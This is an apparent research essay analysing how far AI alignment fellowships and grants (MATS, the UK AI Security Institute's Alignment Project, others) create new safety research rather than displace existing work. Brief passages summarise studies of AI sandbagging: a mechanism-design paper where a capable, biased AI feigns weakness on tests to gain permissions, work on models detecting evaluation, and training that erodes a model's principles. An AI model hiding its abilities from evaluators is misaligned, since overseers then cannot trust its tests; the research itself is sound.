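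Only about 3% of the professors invited completed the survey, though their publications and grants resembled those of the professors who did not. The grants in the survey were hypothetical, and because professors had to pick two options, the results show their priorities and not their total effort. Evidence from real grants points partly the other way. Biomedical scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder whose grants are larger, longer and less restrictive than the NIH's, were more likely to change direction than comparable NIH grantees. Myers and Tham point out that this comparison cannot show which feature of the grants was responsible.

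They conclude that grant design probably affects who applies more than what grantees do with the money. So an alignment funder that wants people from other fields should not expect to get them by enlarging its grants to established safety groups. Those groups would probably expand their existing work, which might still be a good use of the money, especially if they hire from outside.

### How much of this carries over to alignment

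People who already work on machine learning can probably switch into alignment more cheaply than medical researchers can switch specialties. Myers notes that single pieces of laboratory equipment in biomedicine routinely cost more than $100,000. Much of alignment research uses the same programming languages, models and rented computers as the rest of machine learning. Some small experiments cost very little, while an Anthropic fellow's computing would cost $180,000 over a full year. But this is mainly a cost of doing the research rather than of switching, because the same computers can run experiments on deception or on image recognition.

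Shared tools should also make capabilities researchers unusually close to some alignment topics. A paper on training a model to reason and a paper on monitoring its reasoning would use many of the same rare terms, so Myers's algorithm would probably score them as similar. A mathematician who has worked on the theory of AI agents for years, as part of alignment, might be further from the monitoring project. The prediction that nearby researchers come first is therefore about skills and subject matter, and the nearest researchers may not already work on safety.

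Personal conviction further reduces the money needed to get a scientist to switch to alignment. Some people want to work on alignment because they think advanced AI is dangerous, and some fellows are willing to work unpaid. The 2024 slides describe a model by the economist Scott Stern in which a scientist's reward from a job is the wage plus a taste for doing science, so a scientist may accept lower pay for more scientific work. Someone with a strong taste for alignment research may accept a pay cut for the same reason.

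People who need the least persuading are cheap for a funder to recruit, but they are also the most likely to make the move without a grant. If a software engineer would have started safety research after six months anyway, the grant changes little.

Industry pay, however, adds a cost that has little to do with the distance between subjects. A capabilities researcher could find the new subject easy and still be among the most expensive people to recruit. The NIH estimates concern research budgets, and a professor who ignores a funding call normally keeps the same job, but an engineer at an AI company may have to give up salary and shares to change subject. Anthropic's fellowship pays at a rate of about $200,000 a year, which is generous for a recent graduate but a large pay cut for a senior engineer at a leading AI company.

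Mentors are the other bottleneck, particularly for people from distant fields. A newcomer needs someone to explain which problems matter and which approaches have already failed, and funding cannot quickly supply more people who know this. A shortage of mentors would have the same effect as the scarce inputs that Myers and Tham describe. Doubling the money for newcomers without doubling the number of mentors would leave each newcomer with less help and a weaker first year.

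Alignment funders use career transition grants and fellowships to pay people to change subject. Myers wrote in 2019 that virtually no money from any major scientific funder explicitly subsidised this, since grants almost always paid for producing research. These awards also reach many people early in their careers, before they have a specialty to give up. The NIH results are a poor guide to what it costs to attract a 23-year-old graduate, though a better one for a professor with a laboratory. A call for established groups should therefore draw more heavily on researchers from nearby fields than a fellowship does, even when both advertise the same topics.

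The number of people at each distance from alignment research also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 people already do closely related safety research and each has a 10% chance of applying to a call, while another 50,000 work elsewhere in machine learning and each has a 0.1% chance. Each group would send 50 applicants, so half of the applicants would come from outside safety research. If the funder preferred applicants with a record in safety research, most of the grants could still go to people already working in it.

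The mix of researchers should also change as budgets grow. Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, and the number of experienced safety researchers cannot have grown that fast. Once most people in or near the field have funding, funders with more money must support people further from it, give the same people higher pay and larger computing budgets, or leave the money unspent. Only the first option brings in people from other fields or from capabilities work.

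## Researchers who were already working on AI safety

A grant can pay for a year of safety research without increasing the total amount of safety research. This happens most obviously when a safety group uses a grant to hire someone from another safety group, and that person's old project slows down or stops. A fellowship can have a similar effect if it takes on someone who would have spent those months doing much the same research alone. Fellowships also take time from mentors, most of whom are safety researchers with their own projects.

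MATS, which runs a research fellowship, has asked both its fellows and its mentors what they would have done without it. Fellows spend two or three months on a research project, mostly in Berkeley or London, under a mentor from an AI company, a university or a nonprofit. MATS has supported more than 500 fellows since late 2021.

### What the fellows would have done instead

At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its fellows to complete the sentence "If MATS didn't exist, this winter I would most likely be…". Of those who answered, 24% said they would most likely be doing alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they would be doing it with one. 21% said they would be working at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% said they would be taking classes.

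MATS describes the format of this question in two incompatible ways. In the summary of its results, it says that fellows could give several answers, but in the main text it quotes an instruction to pick the one category that fitted best. The second version is more likely, because the four shares add up to only 71%, whereas the three most common answers added up to 137% in summer 2023, when fellows could certainly give several. If fellows picked one answer, 37% of them would have been doing alignment research anyway. If they could pick several, the share could be as low as 24%, because some fellows may have picked both research categories.

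| What fellows would otherwise have done | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Research on their own | 50% | 24% |
| Research with a mentor | 13 fellows | 13% (8 fellows) |
| A job at a technology company | 41% | 21% |
| Studying on their own | 46% | – |
| Classes | – | 13% |

The two columns are not directly comparable. The format changed, and the winter research categories covered only alignment, while at least one summer fellow would have been writing a thesis in pure mathematics. So the drop from 50% to 24% does not show that MATS had started recruiting from further outside alignment research.

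None of these categories separates capabilities work from other technology jobs, although one summer fellow mentioned a supporting role in capabilities research. Fellows were also guessing what they would otherwise have done that winter. One thought they would have worked as a research engineer at an AI lab, but added that "this may not have been realistic".

Sixty-three fellows working for ten weeks contribute about 12 researcher-years. If 37% of that time would have gone into alignment research anyway, the programme added at most 7.6 researcher-years and moved about 4.5 from other alignment work. The move still had some value, because most of those fellows would have worked without a mentor. Suppose a year of research is worth 1 at MATS, 0.9 with a mentor elsewhere, and 0.5 alone. The programme then added about 1.45 through the 2.9 researcher-years from people who would have worked alone,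 and 0.16 through the 1.6 from people with another mentor. The total is about 1.6, roughly a third of what a funder would claim by counting all 4.5 researcher-years in full.

One fellow said that without MATS they would have joined the Astra Fellowship, a similar programme that ran in Berkeley at the same time, and that without Astra they would have continued with a doctorate. Turning down a place at Astra frees it for another applicant, so MATS may have brought someone into safety research from Astra's waiting list who never applied to MATS. In that case, MATS's survey would correctly record the fellow as already being in the field, but the field would still be one person larger.

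### What later cohorts show

The surveys of what fellows would otherwise have done cover only the fourth and fifth cohorts, and MATS has changed a lot since then. It had 429 applicants for winter 2023–24 and about 2,200 for its tenth cohort, in summer 2026, to which it made about 120 offers. In a late 2025 survey, 123 alumni said where they worked and what they credited MATS with, but their answers don't show what they would have done without it.

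According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Of the 188 people whom at least one group of mentors ranked, 86 (46%) were returning applicants. Someone who applies twice has wanted to do safety research for some time, and may well have done some between attempts, but could equally have spent the time in an ordinary job. More than half of all applicants also gave a usable answer when asked how long they had been engaged with AI safety, though this could mean having taken a course.

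MATS's selection process probably favoured insiders too. MATS's *Summer 2025* tells applicants that they need no earlier experience in AI safety. But in 2026, research skills made up half the score of applicants for experimental research. MATS multiplied that half by 1 if an applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they wanted, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.6 if it was distant. Someone with equal marks on every part would lose 20% of their total score for having a distant background. Capabilities experience could presumably count as directly relevant, so this penalty does not fall on everyone outside safety.

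Another part of the application asked people to rank the risks from AI, and MATS scored their rankings against a reference list. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants who scored in the top fifth and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. People who have spent a year reading about AI safety are more likely to know what the reference list looks like. References from people at AI safety organisations also predicted selection better than other references did (MATS, 2026).

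None of this gives a new figure to compare with the 37%. The selection process makes it plausible that at least as large a share of recent fellows would have been doing safety research anyway. But a fivefold increase in applicants must have brought in many people who had barely heard of the field in 2023.

### What the mentors gave up

MATS also asked its winter 2023–24 mentors what they would have had to give up to take one more fellow. Of these mentors, 95% would have made less progress on their own projects, and 20% would have had less time for their other fellows. MATS separately asked how they would have spent the winter if they had not mentored at all. For 74%, mentoring took time from projects they were pursuing anyway. The other 26% would have spent some of the time on projects they had no room for during the programme.

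The safety research lost this way is hard to see in a funder's records because the mentor keeps the same job and the same project, which moves more slowly. MATS does consider this loss when it chooses mentors, since one of its criteria is how they would spend their time without its support. Some mentors would have mentored for another programme, so in their case MATS displaced other mentoring rather than research.

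Fellows' reports roughly indicate the size of the loss. Mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with each fellow, and an average of three. For 63 fellows over ten weeks, three hours a week comes to 1,890 hours, or slightly under one researcher-year. This total counts some hours more than once, because one mentor often met several fellows together, but it leaves out time spent reading applications.

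The mentors gave up about one researcher-year, while the fellows supplied twelve. But the mentors were experienced and many of the fellows were students, so a mentor's year was probably worth more. If it was worth five of a fellow's, the mentors' lost research offsets nearly five of the twelve years. The Center for AI Safety counts a professor's hour as ten of a research scientist's. At that weighting, a cohort whose mentors were all professors would lose more than nine years. Most of MATS's mentors were not professors, so five is probably the more accurate weight.

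Combining this with the fellows' answers gives a crude total for the ten weeks. People who would otherwise not have been doing alignment research contributed at most 7.6 researcher-years, and improving the work of people already in the field added about 1.6, while the mentors lost nearly five. That leaves a net gain of roughly 4.5 researcher-years, out of 12 funded. The total omits the fellows' later careers, which are the main purpose of a fellowship, and the value of whatever the newcomers gave up in other fields.

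It also treats the mentors' time as a complete loss, although some of them got their own research done through their fellows. One mentor said that a project on testing methods for interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) "is getting done, and it otherwise wouldn't have". But many fewer mentors reported that MATS had advanced their own research agenda than had expected it to, which MATS attributed to first-time mentors expecting too much from a ten-week programme.

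### People who do more than one fellowship

A fellowship may recruit people who entered the field through another one. Christopher Clay reviewed the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine late-stage fellowships and found that 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other. About 12.4% of the 647 had done one before, and 11.1% did one afterwards.

| Fellowship | People | Did another before | Did another after |
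|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

ERA fellows seem to go on to other fellowships, while MATS is more often the last one people do. Several of the nine fellowships, including GovAI and Talos, mainly train people for work on AI policy, so the overall figures cover AI safety broadly, not just alignment research. The "after" figures are too low because some of the people Clay counted had not yet finished their fellowship.

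Clay read the 12.4% as a sign that fellowships mostly take people from outside the usual fellowship stream. That is true, but many people work on AI safety without ever doing a fellowship. Clay's count would miss most of the MATS fellows who would otherwise have spent the winter on independent alignment research, a larger group than the 15.1% of MATS fellows who had done an earlier fellowship. The 21.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how many fellows were already in safety research, and is probably too low.

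Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another fellowship. A commenter disagreed, arguing that fellowships combine transition funding with mentorship, and that some people need six months of this and others three. Both could be right about different people. A fellow who turns down a job at a safety group for a second fellowship would have been doing safety research anyway. A fellow with no offers might otherwise have returned to industry or been unemployed.

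MATS fellows who received follow-on grants were also already working on AI safety. After the winter 2023–24 programme, 36 fellows continued their projects for about four more months, usually with money from an outside funder. By then, someone who had been a software engineer in December was a safety researcher with an unfinished paper, which they might have finished in the evenings without further funding. A survey at the end of the extension found that some fellows were considering whether repeating MATS was their best realistic option. Listing these fellows by their original profession in a grant record would count the same move into the field twice.

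### What it means that some would have come unpaid

MATS paid fellows $40 an hour in summer 2023. It then asked alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average answer was $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour, and 35% said they would have taken part without a stipend. In a later survey of 72 alumni of the first four programmes, 30% said the same. The two surveys probably reached many of the same people.

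The surveys suggest that for about a third of the fellows, the stipend itself displaced no work, because they would have left the same job or degree for the same number of weeks that winter without it. The answers don't show that these fellows would have done safety research without the programme, since an unpaid fellow would still have got a mentor, an office, and usually housing and meals. To find out what the whole programme displaced, someone would have to ask them what they would have done if they had not been offered a place.

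The reasons alumni gave do provide limited evidence on this. Some had a job to return to, so they were giving up ordinary work, if only for a few months. Some had other funding, which may already have been a grant for safety research, and in that case the stipend made very little difference. Some had savings, and some expected low pay as a normal part of moving into AI safety.

All these answers came from people who had accepted a place and knew how the programme had turned out. The survey missed anyone who had stayed away because of the stipend. MATS acknowledged both problems but still cut the stipend to $30 an hour, a rate that would have satisfied 85% of the alumni it asked. The saving paid for about 18 more fellows. MATS heard of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher, and there were presumably others.

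If the 18 extra fellows resembled the rest of the cohort, about seven would have been doing alignment research anyway and up to 11 would not. Lowering a payment that many recipients did not need probably brought in more new people than it kept out. The same reasoning could mislead a funder that wanted experienced engineers, who have rent to pay, families to support and much higher salaries to give up. A stipend that loses only 15% of past fellows could lose nearly all of the people who never considered applying because the pay was too low.

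### When moving people still adds something

The usual reply to this is that safety researchers are not interchangeable, and that a person can be in the field and get very little done. Thomas Larsen, for example, who took part in MATS in 2022 and 2023, would otherwise have been working alone on infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how to reason when none of the available hypotheses is exactly right. Larsen chose the subject partly out of a liking for maths. Larsen estimated that MATS made learning about alignment more than three times as fast. In a survey like the winter one, Larsen might have counted as someone who would have done alignment research anyway. This account comes from a testimonial that MATS published, so it is likely to be one of the better cases.

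The alumni survey gives a less selective picture of how much MATS sped up research, although only 46% of alumni answered it. One in ten respondents said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. The value of earlier publication depends on how urgent the research is. At the 20% annual discount in the Center for AI Safety's models, a paper is worth about 12% more if it comes out six months earlier. If research instead loses half its value with each year of delay, the gain is about 41%. The gain is larger if the researcher also starts the next project six months sooner.

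MATS also reports that 78% of alumni thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This is weak evidence for a large gain, because those answers cover a wide range of probabilities and the most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum. Fellows' estimates of their own productivity are also unreliable. The median fellow in winter 2023–24 thought that weekly meetings with a research manager had increased their output by 10% and added ten productive hours, but ten hours is only 2.5% of a ten-week programme.

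Better matching can also add value by moving a researcher to a more useful project. One alumnus called MATS "strangely good at matchmaking" and was still working with the same mentor almost two years later. In the alumni survey, 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator through the programme. Matching failed for one winter fellow, who did the project mostly alone and, towards the end, met a remote mentor for half an hour a week or less. The fellow might have done something similar without MATS.

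MATS's own analysis gives some reason to doubt how well it can pick the right people for a project. Across three cohorts, scores on a coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated the fellows' work. According to MATS, information from the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings in each cohort. This is partly a statistical effect, because a test looks less useful once nearly everyone with a low score has been rejected. Still, MATS can't forecast performance very well, so it can't promise that each fellow it takes from another safety project will do much better work.

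Mentors lost research time, but on average they thought the winter programme had improved their mentoring ability by 18%. One expected to take on two or three interns the next summer, rather than the one or two they might have taken before, and thought MATS had brought this forward by three to six months. If a shortage of mentors limits how many newcomers the field can absorb, a researcher who loses a few weeks of work but learns to supervise one more person a year could contribute more to the field than before, provided they keep mentoring.

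The largest claims concern new organisations. About a tenth of alumni have helped found AI safety organisations or research teams, and MATS counts more than 30 of these. Marius Hobbhahn is the chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. MATS quotes him as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". The founder of Timaeus, another research group, told MATS that it was "very hard to say" how much the programme had influenced the group's founding.

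When safety jobs are scarcer than people who want them, as they have sometimes been, an organisation founded by people already in the field can employ others who would otherwise have had to leave it. Five months after the 2024 extension ended, three of the 18 fellows who responded to a survey had no job, and MATS attributed such cases partly to a gap between the number of safety positions and the number of interested researchers. If a new organisation hires only from other safety groups, its founding just moves people around within the field.

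## Researchers who came from other fields

Some funders try to recruit people from other fields into AI safety. Britain's AI Security Institute leads one of the broadest attempts, an international fund called the Alignment Project. In its 2025 call, *The Alignment Project*, the institute asked for researchers from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before". A grant to such a person should draw them away from work in a field such as economics or physics, without reducing existing safety research.

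Some of the grantees had already moved into alignment when they were funded, and others brought a method they had been developing for years. Junior researchers whom the announcements do not name probably put in much of the time the grants pay for.

### A wide invitation and a narrower selection

The fund drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 applications and chose 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (February 2026). The 60 projects came from only eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

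Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The AI Security Institute's web page for the fund, *The Alignment Project*, lists a total of more than £27 million, which is about £450,000 per project. The institute recommended that projects last six months to two years.

In February the institute promised a second round for the summer of 2026. It now says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The change probably matters most to newcomers, because a safety group whose grant runs out can use its record to apply to other safety funders, while an economist with one unfinished alignment paper may find it easier to go back to economics.

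The Alignment Project was more open to people new to alignment than to people new to research. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and whether the team is likely to deliver. The last criterion includes the team's track record, and applicants had to list their five best earlier outputs relevant to the proposed research. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the institute told career changers that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. It also refused to pay for training because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already.

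An economist can meet these conditions by applying economics to AI, but probably not by retraining as a machine-learning engineer. The rules therefore favoured people who could move into the field without changing their work much. Similarly, funding calls in medical research mostly attract scientists who already work on related topics.

None of the five criteria concerns what applicants would do without the money, although the institute's Challenge Fund has a roughly similar condition.

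Newcomers also got help that most funders do not offer. The institute assigned each shortlisted team a "research sponsor", an alignment expert who helped improve the proposal over three or four weeks. If each of the 101 teams used two days of a sponsor's time, the total was about 200 working days, or slightly under one researcher-year. That seems a small amount of time for a programme of this size.

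### What the grantees had worked on before

Announcements and papers describe the leaders and methods of at least 12 of the funded projects, about a fifth of the total. Project leaders count as already in the field if, before the call opened on 30 July 2025, they had published on alignment, received an alignment grant, or worked in a safety organisation or research group. They count as coming from another field if their post or method is from another field and these sources show no sign of earlier alignment work. Leaders who fit neither category are classed as unclear.

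| Class | Project leaders | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the field | LawZero | A safety nonprofit |
| | Arcadia Impact | Researchers already working on safety |
| | Three group leaders at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Existing safety research |
| | Benjamin Van Roy, Stanford | Alignment papers from 2023 and 2024 |
| Mixed | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, Stanford | Ganguli had an alignment grant in 2022 |
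| From another field | Dirk Bergemann, Yale, and Stephen Morris, MIT | Economists |
| | Alex Smolin, Toulouse, and Piotr Dworczak, Northwestern | Economists |
| | Yonatan Kahn, Toronto | Methods from particle physics |
| Unclear | John Duchi, Stanford | Statistician |
| | Zhijing Jin, Toronto | AI researcher using game theory |
| | Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, Alberta (two projects) | AI researchers using statistics |

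Between four and eight of the 12 projects therefore had at least one leader from outside alignment, counting Silverstein in the mixed case. The range is wide because four cases are unclear. Jin, Kong and Jiang hold Canadian research chairs in AI, so AI is not new to them. However, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026), which announced their grants, describes the work they plan to do but not what they had published.

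The rule probably also counts too many people as newcomers, because an early alignment paper is easy to miss. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), for instance, gives little more than the two economists' positions and their project's title, "Designing Human-AI Interactions: Misalignment, Robustness, and Trust". The 12 are also not a random sample. The AI Security Institute picked three of them to show the range of its portfolio, and picking for range favours unusual backgrounds. The others come mostly from institutions that publicised their grants.

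### Economists with a familiar tool

Bergemann and Morris are the clearest case of researchers applying an established method to a new problem. They work on mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with finding rules, such as auction rules, under which people with private information will behave as the designer wants. Their first paper under the grant, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), treats an AI system as an agent whose preferences and abilities the designer does not know.

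In the simplest version, a person wants the AI's action *a* to match the true situation θ, and loses (*a* − θ)² when it does not. The AI has a bias *b*, so it aims for θ + *b*. The AI can also hide an ability by doing badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but it cannot fake an ability it lacks.

The designer tests the AI and then decides which actions to permit. If more capable systems are less biased, the designer can do as well as if the AI's ability and bias were known from the start, because a capable system earns more freedom by showing ability that a weak, biased system cannot fake. If more capable systems are more biased, testing is useless. A capable system would pretend to be weak to get the freedom meant for more trustworthy ones, so the designer can do no better than give every system the same permissions.

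The paper's problem would be ordinary economics if the AI were a manager who always wants a slightly larger budget than the owner does. The paper builds on Bergemann and Morris's own work from 2005 and 2019, and on a 1986 theory of claims that an agent can only partly verify. The problem is new to them, though, and without the grant they would probably have used the same tools on markets or contracts. For a funder, they are close to ideal outsiders, because the work they set aside is in another field and they need little of the slow first year that makes newcomers less valuable. It is not yet clear how useful the results are, since the paper's examples are deliberately simple and it includes no experiments on real AI systems.

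Some of the Canadian projects have the same structure. Jiang will estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to detect, with statistical tools that, according to Amii (2026), other fields already use for rare events. Kahn will use simulated particle-physics data to study how AI systems learn. Because researchers know the process that produced such data, they can check whether a model has found that process.

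### A physicist with a four-year-old optimiser

Silverstein and Ganguli's grant does not appear to be a similar move from physics and neuroscience, because the method their project tests predates the Alignment Project's call by three and a half years. *Born-Infeld (BI) for AI* (De Luca and Silverstein, 2022) introduced the method, a way of training neural networks called Energy Conserving Descent, in January 2022.

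Training a network means adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its error, or "loss". One can picture a standard optimiser as a ball rolling down a bumpy hill with friction, which comes to rest when it no longer has the energy to climb out of a dip. De Luca and Silverstein removed the friction and borrowed a speed limit from relativistic physics. If *V* is the loss and *E* is the ball's constant energy, their equations imply:

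speed = √(*V* × (1 − *V*²/*E*²))

The ball's speed approaches zero as the loss does, so it spends most of its time where the loss is low. Its movements follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

This work did not begin as alignment research. By March 2023 other researchers were using the optimiser on networks that must obey physical laws (*Probing optimisation in physics-informed neural networks*, 2023). Silverstein and co-authors then adapted it to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026). The method had failed on transformers because part of the network can rotate without changing its output. This symmetry creates a conserved quantity that can stop the loss from falling, much as a planet's angular momentum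 stops it from falling into the sun. Silverstein's team fixed this by breaking the symmetry.

That paper appeared in January 2026. The institute had planned to make its funding decisions in November 2025, so much of the work had probably begun before any grant money arrived. One aim of the funded project is to test whether the same change speeds up training, but the project adds larger experiments and an attempt to steer training towards aligned solutions.

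The grant may therefore have displaced an earlier version of the same research. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of the funded project is worth 1 to alignment, and that a year of the optimiser work Silverstein would have done anyway is worth 0.6 because alignment researchers could have used the results. If nobody else would have continued that work, the grant adds 0.4. A funder who recorded the source as "physics" and used the invented values given earlier for other fields would put the gain at 0.95. Someone who thinks a faster optimiser mainly makes AI more powerful would choose different values for both the funded and the displaced work.

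Ganguli had already received alignment funding. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists him among the recipients of a $16.6 million round of grants in April 2022, for research on interpretability.

### People who had already switched

Van Roy's background is in operations research, the mathematics of making good decisions with limited resources. The funded project, *A Mathematical Model of Misalignment*, will study how training can produce a dangerous AI system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Van Roy had already changed fields before the grant, so it did not recruit a researcher from another field, although Van Roy's university department would suggest that it did.

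In *RLHF and IIA* (December 2023), Xu, Dong, Van Roy and colleagues showed that the standard method of training AI on people's preferences relies on an assumption from the theory of choice, that adding a third option does not change how someone compares the first two. When the assumption fails, training can reward answers that people do not prefer. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (2024), also from Van Roy's group, is about an AI that must learn how the world works and what a person wants at the same time. It uses a decision method that Van Roy had helped to introduce about ten years earlier.

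Van Roy had already applied an old method to a new problem before the Alignment Project existed, so the grant probably displaced other alignment research.

Duchi leads a second Stanford project, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, on what data an AI needs to reflect people's honest preferences. If Duchi and Johari would otherwise have worked on ordinary statistics and market design, the grant brings two new people into the field and moves Van Roy, who was already there, from one alignment project to another.

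Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero to build AI that is safe by design, so its grant required no change of subject. The money supports LawZero's main project, "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The grant brings someone in from another field only if LawZero uses it to hire a person who would not otherwise have worked on safety.

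Established safety researchers can, however, produce useful results quickly. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), a project at Arcadia Impact funded by the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, tested whether training a model on documents about good principles makes it act on them later. In one setting, the trained model followed its principles 90% of the time. The figure fell to 13% after the researchers changed 2% of the examples in a later stage of training to favour profit. Economists with no experience of training large models would have needed a lot of help to run this experiment. A funder has to weigh such results against the larger change that a grant makes to what outsiders work on.

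### The professor's time and the junior researcher's

Classifying grants by their leaders assumes that the leaders do the work, but in universities a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher often does most of it. The AI Security Institute told applicants that it had no preference between funding a professor's time and a postdoc's.

The Tübingen grant pays for five researchers to work full-time for two years on whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety*. That is ten researcher-years. The three group leaders already worked on safety, but if each gives a tenth of their time, they will add only 0.6 researcher-years, or about 6% of the total. Two of the leaders joined the institute in September and October 2025, around the time of the application process, so they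 were presumably still hiring. What this grant displaced depends mainly on what the five researchers would otherwise have done.

Coefficient Giving's grants to universities raise the same issue. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) describes a grant of $412,500 over two years. The grant supports the two professors, their doctoral students and a postdoc, who will teach AI systems to recognise and avoid unsafe actions. That is about $206,000 a year for the whole team, so it cannot pay for much of the professors' time unless very little is left for anyone else.

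Without the grant, a junior researcher would usually have taken their next-best post, which need not be in the professor's field. A postdoc on an economist's alignment project might have taken a job at a central bank or an AI company. A doctoral student might have stayed in the same group and worked on a different chapter of their thesis. The Alignment Project probably funded many students like this, who were already in a group, because it pays for a student's work only during the project, not for a full four-year doctorate. It also wanted projects to start within about two weeks of signing the agreement. The institute allowed extra time for hiring, but a professor who already had students could start at once.

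Author lists don't show who did the work either. Bergemann and Morris's paper has a third author, Andrew Koh of Columbia and Google DeepMind, whom the funder did not name in its announcement. The three are listed alphabetically, as is usual in economics, so the order doesn't show how much each contributed.

How much it matters where a professor came from depends on the value of their time. In a hypothetical two-year project, a professor works one day in ten alongside a full-time postdoc and a full-time doctoral student. The professor contributes 0.2 of the 4.2 researcher-years, or about 5%. The Center for AI Safety gives a professor ten times the weight of a scientist, and a doctoral student a tenth. If the postdoc counts as a scientist, these weights raise the professor's share to about 48%. A professor could well deserve that weight for choosing a good problem and preventing a year of wasted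 work, but not for only approving paperwork.

### Other ways of looking for newcomers

Open Philanthropy's $40 million call in 2025 was also open to people who had hardly considered its topics. Applicants had to write only 300 words at first, and newcomers got a separate reading order that began with the reasons to worry about AI. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had recently seen "many researchers switch into safety research and produce impactful work". This encouraged outsiders to apply, but it also means some of the best candidates from other fields had switched before the call. By 2025, a grant to one of them would have displaced other safety research, as with Van Roy.

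Open Philanthropy's choice of topics favoured a narrower group of outsiders than the Alignment Project's did. It marked eight of its 21 research areas as favourites, all involving experiments on language models or close analysis of their internal workings. It set a high bar for conceptual work and for entirely new approaches to aligning superhuman AI. A machine-learning researcher could find a suitable area fairly easily, but Bergemann and Morris's project doesn't closely match any of them. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list leaned towards topics its evaluators knew well.

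The call also let researchers apply for money to start a university laboratory even if they thought they might go into industry instead. An undecided researcher might have taken a grant in place of a job at a company, but a list of grantees would show that person only as a new professor.

Experienced people outside research have fewer routes into AI safety. The Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for professionals moving into the field, received more than 700 applications for its first cohort in 2026, nearly as many as the Alignment Project received for grants of up to £1 million. Jacob, one of the organisers, wrote in notes for unsuccessful applicants that most of them had not absorbed the field's priorities. The organisers interviewed almost everyone who could explain those priorities clearly. They also looked for signs of commitment that required sacrifice, such as taking time off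 work to study or running a reading group on Saturdays.

These are sensible ways to find people who will follow through, but they also favour those who were already moving into the field. Someone who has left a job to study AI safety may need the workshop much less than an equally able engineer who has only just heard of the field. The Alignment Project addressed the same lack of knowledge by giving promising teams a sponsor who could explain what the field needed. This approach costs more per person and probably reaches people earlier.

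Participants miss three days of ordinary work to attend the workshop. Almost all its effect on other fields comes from participants who later leave their careers in those fields, and it is too early to know how many will.

### What the home fields lose

The total loss to other fields is probably small. If a researcher-year costs £100,000, the Alignment Project's £27 million pays for about 270 of them. If half came from outside alignment and ten disciplines shared the loss equally, each would lose 13 or 14 researcher-years over the life of the grants. That would barely affect a discipline with thousands of researchers, but it could harm a small specialty if several of its leading people moved at once. Studies of energy research have not settled how much other fields lose when money draws scientists towards one subject.

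When researchers keep using the methods of their old field, that field may lose less by their move. One result in Bergemann and colleagues' paper generalises a 1987 theorem in economics, so economists benefit from the work too. Better statistics for rare failures could also be useful outside AI. Subtracting the full value of a forgone economics or statistics paper from the value of such a project would overstate the loss, because the project partly replaces that paper. Vaccine research gets no similar benefit when someone leaves it to train language models.

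A field can lose junior researchers for much longer than it loses their supervisors. A physics professor who spends a day a week on alignment still teaches physics, supervises physicists and can return full-time when the grant ends. A student who writes a thesis on alignment will look for jobs with that thesis, and may never work in physics again. A two-year grant could then take the student out of physics for most of a career, provided the student would otherwise have stayed.

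## Researchers who left or avoided capabilities work

A grant can reduce capabilities work by drawing away someone who already does it or someone who would otherwise have started. If an engineer leaves a job training models at an AI company to take a grant, or a graduate turns down the same job to take one, the company has one fewer researcher, at least until it finds someone else. But only the engineer's CV names the company, so the graduate would look like any other computer science student in a list of grantees.

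Grants probably keep more people from entering capabilities work than they draw out of it, because so many recipients are early in their careers. Of the 72 alumni who answered MATS's 2024 survey, 40% had no degree beyond a bachelor's and another 40% had a master's as their highest degree. Turning down an offer is also easier than giving up a job, with its salary, colleagues and shares.

Avoiding capabilities work is much harder to observe than leaving it, because declined offers are private and many people never get as far as an offer. Someone who accepts a grant in March, for example, will not find out whether an AI company would have hired them in May.

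### What it costs to leave an AI company

MATS offered its summer 2026 fellows $15,000 for 12 weeks, or $1,250 a week, plus housing, meals and travel. Anthropic's fellowship pays about three times as much a week, and a permanent job as a senior engineer presumably pays much more than either.

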